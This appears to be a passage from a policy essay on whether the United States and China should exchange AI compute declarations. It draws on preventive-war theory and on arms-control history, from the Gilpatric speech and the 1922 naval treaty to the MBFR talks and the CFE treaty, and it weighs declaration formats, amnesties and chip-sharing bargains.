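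*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that can observe its rival's nuclear work only imperfectly. This can lead to surprises, crises over suspected progress, and even mistaken preventive wars. Secrecy protects a state that is close to success, but it can also lead a rival to attack an innocent one.

Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so the AI race is closer to another case in the 2012 paper, in which neither state has the new weapon. In that case, it matters which state is more likely to get it first. Suppose each state has a strength of 0.5, and getting the weapon alone would raise one to 0.9 and lower the other to 0.1. If each has a 10 percent chance of getting it this year, neither expects to lose strength. If the United States has a 20 percent chance and China has a 5 percent chance, China expects its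 strength to fall by 0.06 within the year.

Compute ratios matter to a trailing state considering preventive action because they are evidence of its rival's chances of developing superintelligence. But Bas and Coe argue that preventive war is less likely when states are unsure what the next technology will do, and nobody can predict with much confidence how superintelligence would change the military balance.

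In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take a more favourable view of transparency. They argue that a state does better not to start a dangerous programme if its rival could see the investment and would go to war to stop it. Preventive war becomes possible when the investment is hard to see. One state may then gamble on secrecy, and the other may attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro say the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

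On their account, visibility prevents war by discouraging the build-up itself. It hasn't discouraged American AI companies, which announce enormous data centres and keep building them. Either Beijing doesn't expect the resulting shift in power to be worth a war, or Americans don't believe China would fight over it. Because the build-up is already under way, Bas and Coe's advice about a fast-moving programme fits the American position better.

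### The Gilpatric speech and the missiles in Cuba

The closest historical case is a speech in which the United States publicly exposed Soviet weakness. By September 1961, American analysts had learned from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev was still using his supposed strength to press the Western powers to leave Berlin, and the Kennedy administration decided to reveal that he was bluffing.

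The Kennedy administration had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, disclose the American lead in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. Gilpatric listed American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by attacking first. He added that the Iron Curtain wasn't so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

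Gilpatric spoke while the Soviet Communist Party was holding a congress in Moscow. Two days later the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the delegates that the American threat didn't frighten them. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech couldn't have caused it, though the explosion looked like a reply. On 17 October, also before the speech, Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a Berlin settlement, so the speech couldn't have caused that retreat either.

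In May 1962 Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. The 40 planned launchers would have roughly doubled the number of land-based Soviet missiles able to hit the United States. An American U-2 photographed the sites in October. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for several days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

Historians disagree about how much the speech contributed to the deployment. Roger Hilsman, who ran intelligence at the State Department, and Arnold Horelick, an analyst at RAND, both explained the deployment as a quick way to repair the strategic balance after the bluff failed. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), add that American boasting about superiority made Khrushchev fear that Washington meant to exploit it.

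Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), give more weight to the defense of Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that his main aim was to protect Cuba, but also that the missiles would have "equalized" the balance of power. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey.

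The argument that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba has weaknesses. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, and his engineers' slow progress on new ones would have worried him even without the speech. He also didn't act until seven months after it. But a wish to protect Cuba doesn't fully explain why he chose missiles that could reach American cities, since Soviet troops with short-range arms might have deterred an invasion.

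While other governments believed Khrushchev had a large missile force, he could get some of the benefits of one without paying for it. Gilpatric's speech probably mattered because it publicly contradicted that belief. Khrushchev then needed actual missiles within range of the United States, and putting them in Cuba was the fastest way to get them. Nobody can separate this motive from his others well enough to say that he would have kept missiles out of Cuba if Gilpatric had stayed silent.

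A compute exchange would differ importantly from Gilpatric's disclosure, which exposed a rival without its consent during a crisis. China would choose to take part and would receive American figures in return. A much closer parallel would be an American official publishing a secret estimate of China's chips to win an argument over Taiwan.

After the United States exposed Soviet inferiority in nuclear missiles, the Soviet Union took the dangerous shortcut of placing missiles in Cuba rather than starting a preventive war. The United States then risked war to stop it, and some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites before they were ready. A declared compute gap could create a similar risk if it pushed China into a secret crash programme and Washington discovered it.

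### The argument that rivals will sabotage dangerous AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for expecting preventive action over AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first covertly and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres.

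"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers. The paper expects the threat to be stabilizing, because a government that knows its rivals would respond this way has less reason to attempt such a bid. That might delay superintelligence and give everyone more time.

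A state that can't tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary AI business might sabotage both. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that it can leave the ordinary business alone. They compare this transparency to the Open Skies Treaty, which eventually put Eisenhower's idea of mutual overflights into practice. They also suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, reporting whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing its owner's code.

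Exchanging chip totals would not provide this kind of transparency, because the totals don't show how the chips are being used. Disclosing a total could even undermine the scheme, since it would reveal that a country had enough compute to bid for dominance without showing whether it was doing so.

Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a government might not notice a rival's breakthrough in time, and that sabotage might only delay the project. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project can go from useful to threatening without any visible event. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines would have to be clearer and be set earlier, well before anyone was close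 to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not stop a determined programme, and it is hard to picture a government going to war with a nuclear power over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly, and they cite American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that nuclear powers sometimes run such risks.

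### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, because they may misread each other and strike out of fear. She would rather see fast development that rivals can observe, and she lists compute footprints (the amount of hardware a project uses) among the signs that would let them follow it. Tracking compute and electricity use could reveal progress or restraint without intrusive inspections.

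This is the strongest argument in the collection for something like a compute declaration, but it mainly addresses Fearon's problem of disagreement. Better information would stop a government from attacking over a breakthrough that its rival hadn't made. It wouldn't help if the breakthrough was real and the government correctly expected to lose power. Kreps suggests that advanced AI might improve crisis decisions by forecasting how each side would react. Such forecasts could reduce mistakes, but they wouldn't give a rising state a way to bind itself.

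In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that speed is the problem. Fast competition encourages developers to neglect safety, and a state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first. Brundage wants shared safety standards with verification, so that threats could punish specific violations. He considers such threats less dangerous than those driven by a general fear of falling behind. A chip count could help enforce a standard that limited compute, but without such a standard, no count would be a violation.

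Katzke and Futerman describe three circumstances in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, it might hide how close it was, or its rivals might believe they could still win. An honest American declaration would make the last two less likely. A Chinese leader who accepted a ratio of eight to one, and who thought chips decided the race, would find it harder to believe that China could win. But the two countries' best models are only months apart, which makes a Chinese win easier to believe in and may be one reason the compute gap has not caused more alarm.

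### Whether compute totals forecast a loss of power

A chip count would prompt an attack only if a Chinese planner guessed that more chips would produce much better AI, that the better AI would produce military advantages, and that those advantages would be large enough to change the terms China could get in a dispute. The planner would also have to guess that all of this would happen before China could catch up or copy the technology.

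None of those steps is automatic. Parrack estimates that research speed rises much more slowly than compute. Fearon notes in the RAND collection that even a brilliant design for a new weapon needs factories, and that armed forces must then make thousands of small decisions to put the weapon to use. These delays would give a rival time to respond.

Production figures are better evidence of a coming shift than existing chip stocks. With smuggled chips included, the American lead in compute was about 7.5 to 1 at the end of 2025. If American companies took 70 percent of Nvidia's expected 2026 output and China added only Huawei's output, the ratio would reach about 11 to 1 within a year. The 70 percent is a guess, and the calculation leaves out Google's own chips and China's imports, but it shows that a production forecast can give a very different picture from a count of existing chips.

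This makes it hard to decide what a declaration should contain. China could reassure Washington for longer by declaring its orders and factory output as well as its stock. The same details from the United States could alarm Beijing, because they would give it an official forecast of how fast China was falling behind.

China can already read Nvidia's accounts and the cloud companies' spending plans, so a planner inclined to see a deadline for preventive action in those figures wouldn't need to wait for official disclosure. Evidence that AI had begun to improve itself without much human help would probably change the planner's estimate of the time left to act far more than news of another million chips.

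### What nuclear weapons do to the argument

Fearon's essay gives a more basic reason to doubt that China would attack. He argues that advanced AI won't free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its rival's weapons at once, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. A country that feared better missile defences could find other ways to deliver a bomb, and no computer could predict a general who chose a plan by tossing a coin. If China can still destroy American cities after losing the AI race, it keeps the power to refuse American demands on its most vital interests.

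In the condition above, this keeps *p*₂ from falling too far and also raises *c*. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *δ* = 5, everything at stake now and later is worth 6. Even a state that expected to lose all its strength would not fight if *c* exceeded 1.4, less than a quarter of that total. Two nuclear powers could expect far greater losses from an all-out war.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from decision-makers' perceptions of it, and a government could act on a mistaken fear that its deterrent was about to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of such a failure seriously and suggest that AI might one day locate submarines and mobile launchers. American companies and officials who promise lasting military superiority through AI give Beijing a reason to believe it, regardless of the chip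 count.

Limited action would also harm the trailing state less than war would. Katzke and Futerman think a trailing state might expect to contain the fighting if it attacked only AI facilities, and they cite simulated AI races in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. The simulations are weak evidence because the players risk nothing, but the reasoning is plausible. Suppose sabotage would raise the attacker's later strength from 0.10 to 0.15. With *δ* = 5, that gain is worth 0.25, and the attacker might accept the risk if it expected to lose less than that from discovery and retaliation.

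Nuclear weapons therefore deter open attacks much more effectively than they deter deniable ones. They don't remove the danger of a war over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A Chinese leader already considering force against the island might see the damage to American AI as one more advantage.

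### Data-centre locations as targets

A full register like the one in the draft treaty might help someone attack a data centre, though a national total wouldn't. The addresses would be the least valuable part to an attacker, since large data centres are already easy to find. Chinese planners could learn more from the lists of chips and connections, because those would show which few sites mattered most for training a powerful model.

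The same details could also protect some sites. An attacker who knew that a cluster served hospitals or ordinary customers would have less reason to hit it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections that distinguish such sites from dangerous projects. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This makes sense if an attack is coming anyway, but a government might also be more willing to strike a remote site.

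The United States and the Soviet Union could exchange the coordinates of their silos partly because each also had missiles on submarines, which the other couldn't find. AI has no obvious equivalent to those submarines. A data centre can't move, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. But losing data centres would not prevent the United States from retaliating with its existing weapons, so knowing where they are would be much less useful to a Chinese attacker than knowing where the submarines are.

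China would take a larger risk than the United States by listing its sites, because Washington knows less about Chinese sites than Beijing knows about American ones, and because the leading state can also have preventive motives. In Bas and Coe's main case, the leading state attacks to keep its advantage. If Chinese chip production grows as quickly as the most optimistic forecasts for 2030 suggest, American officials could come to see the United States as the declining side, and they would still have the register of Chinese sites.

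## How the form of a declaration changes its effect

A register of sites would be far more useful to an attacker than a national total. Governments can choose from many formats between these two, and can decide who sees the figures, when, and with what proof. Almost every choice that reduces one danger has some other drawback. Past declarations between unequal forces suggest that the trailing state will want more than information in return.

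### The same stocks in three formats

Suppose the United States holds 10 million H100-equivalents and China holds 1.2 million. (All numbers here are invented.) The two governments could publish the ratio, 8.3 to 1, or they could exchange confidential ranges, with the United States reporting 8 to 12 million and China 1 to 1.5 million. They could also exchange confidential lists of every site with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents. The American list might show 60 sites with 8 million in total, the largest holding 500,000. The Chinese list might show eight sites with 600,000 in total, the largest holding 150,000.

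| Format | American officials conclude | Chinese officials conclude | The two publics conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ratio | China has 1.2 million | The United States has 10 million, and Beijing can no longer dispute the gap | Americans are far ahead, and China's government admits it |
| Confidential ranges | The lead is between 6.7 and 10 to 1 | The same | Very little, unless someone leaks the ranges |
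| Confidential list of large sites | The largest American site is only 3.3 times the size of the largest Chinese one, and China has an unknown number of chips in smaller sites | A few American sites matter most for large training runs | Nothing, or, after a leak, that the lead is 13 to 1 and where the sites are |

Each government knows its own stock, so it can use the ratio to work out the other's. Publishing the ratio therefore has all the political drawbacks of publishing totals.

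The list makes the gap look wider than it is. The threshold leaves out a fifth of the American stock but half of the Chinese stock, because China has smaller clusters as well as fewer chips. A politician could accurately quote 13 to 1 to argue that the race is over, or 3.3 to 1 to argue that it is close.

A range gives a state that plans for the worst case most of the benefit of an exact count. Suppose American officials had feared that China held as many as 2.8 million chips. A confirmed range of 1 to 1.5 million would lower their worst-case estimate by 1.3 million, while an exact count of 1.2 million would lower it by 1.6 million. But fixed ranges can make a small increase look large. If the next range ran from 1.5 to 2.25 million, a state that grew from 1.49 to 1.51 million would raise its rival's worst-case estimate by 750,000. Letting each state choose its own range, with a top no more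 than one and a half times the bottom, would avoid such jumps.

### Making inferiority official in 1922

Publishing a declaration makes lying riskier, because companies, researchers and other governments can compare the figures with what they know. Leaders can also use the figures to calm their own critics, which Eisenhower couldn't do with his secret photographs. But publication exposes the trailing state to embarrassment, which could push its leaders to race to catch up.

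The best evidence on this comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. According to 1914-1918-online, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed to stop building battleships and other capital ships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 10:10:6, usually quoted as 5:5:3.

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength. In *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, Oh (2025) explains that Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending one. By that standard, the American fleet would be just too small to attack if Japan had 70 percent of its strength (1.43 times the size of Japan's fleet), but large enough if Japan had 60 percent (1.67 times).

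Japan accepted 60 percent because it got concessions in return. The United States and Britain agreed not to fortify their Pacific islands any further, so an American fleet would have to cross the ocean without strong forward bases and would arrive weaker. Japan also kept the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap. The U.S. Naval Institute calls this exchange the essential naval bargain. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out. He knew Japan couldn't afford to keep up if the Americans went on building.

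The treaty restrained the powers. They scrapped ships as it required, and the military share of Japanese government spending fell from 47.8 percent in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930, though Japan was also cutting its budgets for other reasons. But the treaty set no overall limit on cruisers or submarines, so the navies competed over those. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan almost 70 percent in these smaller ships but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

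The official ratio didn't cause an immediate backlash in Japan. A crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the delegates when they came home from London in June 1930. But Vice Admiral Kato Kanji had sworn in 1922 that "war with America starts today!" and spent the next decade campaigning against the ratio. Sympathetic journalists argued the navy factions' cases in public, according to *Return to great power competition*, and the ratio was easy to argue about because it was a single number.

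Japanese politics turned against the naval treaties after 1930. Oh argues that Japan's leaders had accepted a smaller navy in exchange for standing among the great powers, and that the Depression discredited them and their policies. A gunman fatally wounded the prime minister who had backed the London treaty, and naval officers and army cadets murdered another prime minister in 1932. By 1934 Japan was demanding parity, and its delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, puts more weight on the navy's real security concerns and on civilian leaders too weak to overrule it.

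The public ratio isn't the main cause in either explanation, but it gave the treaty's opponents a lasting grievance. Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had helped negotiate the 1930 compromise, said in 1934 that the Japanese people would see even a disguised ratio as "a perpetuation of naval inferiority". Chinese leaders might likewise accept an official compute ratio for years and then find it impossible to defend after a recession or a change of leadership.

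### When the count decides who has to cut

Exact figures matter most when they determine what each side must give up. In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops to about 700,000. It said it had 777,000 and estimated that the Pact had 925,000, so the Pact would have to make much deeper cuts. The Soviet delegation objected even to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*.

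The Warsaw Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops. NATO's estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher (Brady 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The Pact claimed the two sides were already roughly equal and proposed that both cut by the same percentage.

In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's own troop count. Under that count, it would have withdrawn 105,000 troops. If NATO's count was right, at least 850,000 would have remained. NATO refused, and the talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

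The Western figures were uncertain too. In July 1973 two White House aides told Henry Kissinger that the data were "turning to jelly", because the CIA had just found at least 70,000 and possibly 120,000 more Soviet troops in the area. That revision was almost as large as the later disagreement between the two alliances. The aides' memorandum appears in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American diplomatic records.

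In the Vienna talks, the disputed troops came to about 19 percent of the number the Warsaw Pact declared. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by more than China's entire lawful stock. If chip limits depended on a declared baseline, the United States and China could easily argue about it for as long as the diplomats in Vienna did.

Exchanging only totals avoids part of this problem, since no figure would oblige anyone to cut. But a state that expects limits later will choose its first declaration with them in mind. States would have less reason to misreport if they declared ranges at first and explicitly agreed not to use them as the baseline for any later treaty.

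### Declaring planned growth

A count of current chips can't reassure a planner who fears what the rival will build next. The Washington naval treaty addressed this to a small extent by requiring each power to report promptly when it authorized a replacement for an old battleship or carrier, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The United States, Britain and France went much further in 1936, after Japan left the talks. Each had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. Each also had to report the size, speed and guns of every warship at least four months before laying the keel, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The information stayed confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish it.

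Japan refused to join. Its navy minister explained that publishing future plans would harm Japan's security and drag it into a naval race, according to Grew (1936), the American ambassador in Tokyo.

In February 1938 Britain asked Japan whether it was building battleships larger than treaty limits allowed. In its note, printed in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Britain warned that it would otherwise have to assume Japan was. The foreign secretary told Parliament that Japan had declined to give the information (Hansard, 1938). According to another report in Papers Past, Japan replied that withholding the information didn't prove it was exceeding those limits.

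On thin evidence, Britain and the United States then treated the reports about Japan's ships as true and dropped the treaty's size limit for their own battleships. In a telegram that March, the U.S. State Department (1938) objected to one legal route out of the limit because there was "no completely convincing evidence". According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles explained Japan's silence by saying that a country with a weaker navy can't do without secrecy.

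The suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, the previous November. But Britain would have reached the same conclusion about an innocent country that refused to answer. If the United States formally asked China for its chip orders and China refused, American worst-case estimates could be higher than if nobody had asked.

Rules for chips modeled on those of 1936 might have each country declare its orders and factory plans for the coming year and give notice before switching on a very large cluster. Such forecasts would reassure Washington more than Beijing. A four-month wait between notice and switching on would be hard for American companies to accept, because it is about half of their six- to nine-month lead in models.

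### Withholding addresses and checking the count

Leaving locations out of a declaration protects sites from attack and makes it harder for American officials to trace China's suppliers, but it also prevents inspectors from visiting the sites.

As a compromise, a state could list each site by code number and chip count, and reveal an address only when inspectors select that site for a visit. If a state lists 100 sites and gives false counts for ten of them, inspectors who pick ten sites at random have a 67 percent chance of choosing at least one false entry. With 13 sites, the chance rises to 77 percent. In the earlier example, inspections changed a worst-case planner's mind only if they would catch hidden chips about three times in four, so 13 visits would be just enough, and the other 87 addresses would stay secret.

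A declaration that lists sites by code number instead of address works only if inspectors arrive before the owner can move chips in or out. It also can't reveal a site that isn't on the list, so inspectors would still have to compare the declared total with trade and production records. At least until the first visits, the state receiving the list would have to trust its rival that the code numbers stood for real places.

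An unverified declaration avoids all these difficulties and might be a reasonable first step if the aim is only to settle how each side counts its compute. It would do little to reassure anyone who expects the other side to lie.

### Who declares first

When one side declares first, the other can choose counting rules that suit it. This happened in Europe in the winter of 1988–89, just before talks on a new conventional forces treaty. In November 1988, NATO published figures that put the Warsaw Pact's main battle tanks at 51,500 and its own at 16,424, and challenged the Pact to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

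The Pact published its own figures in January. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that the Pact admitted to having 59,470 tanks, even more than NATO had estimated, but credited NATO with 30,690. The Pact still claimed "rough parity" overall. Its count included sailors, of whom NATO had about twice as many, and light tanks and smaller guns that NATO's figures left out.

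Agreeing on the rules and exchanging sealed figures on the same day would prevent this, but negotiating the rules could take years. A staged exchange could start sooner, and either side could stop if the other didn't respond. The United States is the natural country to go first with chips, since so much about its compute is already public. It could begin with a rough total and the method behind it, and hold back details by site until China had disclosed its own total and method.

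The Vienna dispute had blocked agreement for 15 years, but the new talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar ceilings on artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. The Pact had to give up about 39,500 tanks and NATO about 10,700 according to the figures the Pact had published in 1989, but according to NATO's figures, NATO didn't have to give up any.

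Publishing the data didn't produce this result. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and had already announced that he would cut the army by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said in January 1989 that figures "should not become an obstacle to politics". Then the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and the Pact's armies stopped being a single force. The historian Christoph Bluth has found in Eastern archives that Soviet commanders thought the balance was shifting toward the West in the 1980s, so they may have valued their numerical lead less. The CIA (1976) had noted in a briefing that NATO offset the Pact's two-to-one lead in tanks with twice as many major anti-tank missile launchers.

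Even then, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, before the official count. A count of chips would need to include equipment that either country had recently sent abroad.

The CFE case also shows that weaker states do not always prefer secrecy. NATO had fewer tanks but published its figures first, because it wanted the other side to make cuts and being outnumbered supported its argument. China could use its compute deficit in the same way only if the United States were willing to discuss limiting American compute, and so far the United States talks only about limiting China's.

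### An amnesty for diverted chips

China is more likely to declare its chips honestly if it can safely include smuggled ones. Under an amnesty, the United States would promise not to use the declaration to prosecute anyone over listed chips that were already in China on a certain date, or to cut off the companies that held them.

The obvious objection is that an amnesty rewards smuggling. Buyers who expected another amnesty later would also pay more for smuggled chips now. At Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, smugglers could bring in about 240,000 more H100-equivalents during six months of public negotiation. Setting the amnesty's cutoff date before the talks began would remove the incentive to smuggle in more chips during them, though it would be hard to prove when a chip had arrived.

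Congress would probably object to letting accused smugglers go. A narrower promise might be easier to pass. It could protect the Chinese owners of listed chips but not the exporters, and let prosecutors use evidence they had gathered elsewhere. Chinese owners might not trust that promise, however, since a serial number could still lead investigators to their suppliers.

### A bargain that depends on the size of the gap

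Japan accepted an inferior ratio in return for limits on American bases, which suggests that disclosure might go better if it came with a benefit for the trailing state. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They show that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one technology by sharing others. When the stakes are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

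The inspiration is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its original draft simply divided the world into countries that could have nuclear weapons and countries that couldn't. Several countries in the second group were close to being able to build a bomb, and they objected. The final 1968 text promised the countries without weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now shares that knowledge and inspects how they use it.

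In the model, two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI, one discovery at a time. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each discovery is worth *α* per period to a state that has it alone, and the states split that value equally if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore transfers *α*/2 per period from the leader to the laggard.

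Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

Stafford and Trager work through an example with *α* = 0.9. Transformative AI brings the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4.

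| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Accepts the deal | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Accepts the deal | No race |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers to race | Race |

A laggard that is very close behind thinks it can win. A leader that is far ahead doesn't fear losing and sees no reason to share. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up whether or not the leader shares anything.

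The leader could also pay the laggard in cash, but then the gap would keep growing. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the cash and race now. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to race again if the leader cheats. (With other numbers, only the cash deal works.)

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive when one side can't see whether the other is complying. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely and costly, a laggard gains too little from secret research to make cheating worthwhile. This is encouraging for chip declarations, which will never be perfectly checkable, but the result depends on how far off transformative AI is and how likely and costly accidents are.

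The model can't show whether the real gap is the right size for a bargain, because nobody knows how many discoveries a given number of chips will produce. An eight-to-one lead in compute looks like the bottom row, where the leader won't share, but the much smaller lead in AI models looks more like the top row, where the laggard would rather race. A declaration could make a bargain less likely if the official ratio convinced Americans that they had nothing to fear.

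### Offering chips

Washington could offer China access to chips in return for a verified declaration. Suppose American companies in the invented example add 5 million H100-equivalents in a year. China would have to add 600,000 to keep the ratio at 8.3 to 1. If its own factories made 400,000, Washington could license the sale of the other 200,000 and limit them to data centres that had admitted inspectors.

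In the model, selling chips would resemble sharing technology, because the buyer keeps them if the deal collapses. Renting them out would be closer to paying cash, since the United States could end the arrangement at any time. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to insist on sales, and American officials to offer only rentals.

The main objection is that a data centre full of new chips can train the system that Washington fears. Nuclear technology has the same problem. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure whether enriched uranium is missing, whereas confirming that every chip is in place doesn't show what the chips have been computing.

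Politics in both countries also work against trading chips for compute figures, since Washington is tightening its controls and Beijing is steering its companies toward Chinese chips. Chinese officials will have learned from the brief American ban on the H20 how quickly the supply can stop and start. But exchanging figures is a much smaller concession than the one in the model, where the laggard gives up the race, so a modest and reversible supply of chips might be enough to secure it.

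### Limiting the leader

The United States could instead accept limits on itself, as it did in 1922. But a common ceiling on total compute, like the CFE ceilings on tanks, is not feasible. In the invented example, American companies would have to give up 8.8 million H100-equivalents to match China, and their customers are using most of them.

An equal limit on a single activity would require far smaller concessions. The two countries might agree not to train any model above a certain size without notifying each other, or not to train one at all until they had agreed on safety tests. China would be formally equal under such a rule, even if the declared stocks were very unequal. That status might matter as much to Beijing as parity came to matter to Tokyo. The draft superintelligence treaty also applies the same training limits to everyone.

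American critics would reply that under a limit on training size, the United States would give up the main use of its lead, while China would give up something it could hardly do anyway. The limit would also become looser as methods improved, because developers could build stronger models with the same computing power. Chinese officials might not see the limit as a real concession, since the United States could still run many more experiments below it than China could.

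Washington might also make a promise like its 1922 pledge not to fortify Pacific islands, which left the American fleet large but made it less threatening to Japan. It could promise, for example, not to use AI to track China's nuclear missile submarines. That would address a fear that matters more to China's survival than the number of chips in Texas. Japan could check the 1922 promise by looking at the islands, but China would have no comparable way to see what software the US Navy was running.
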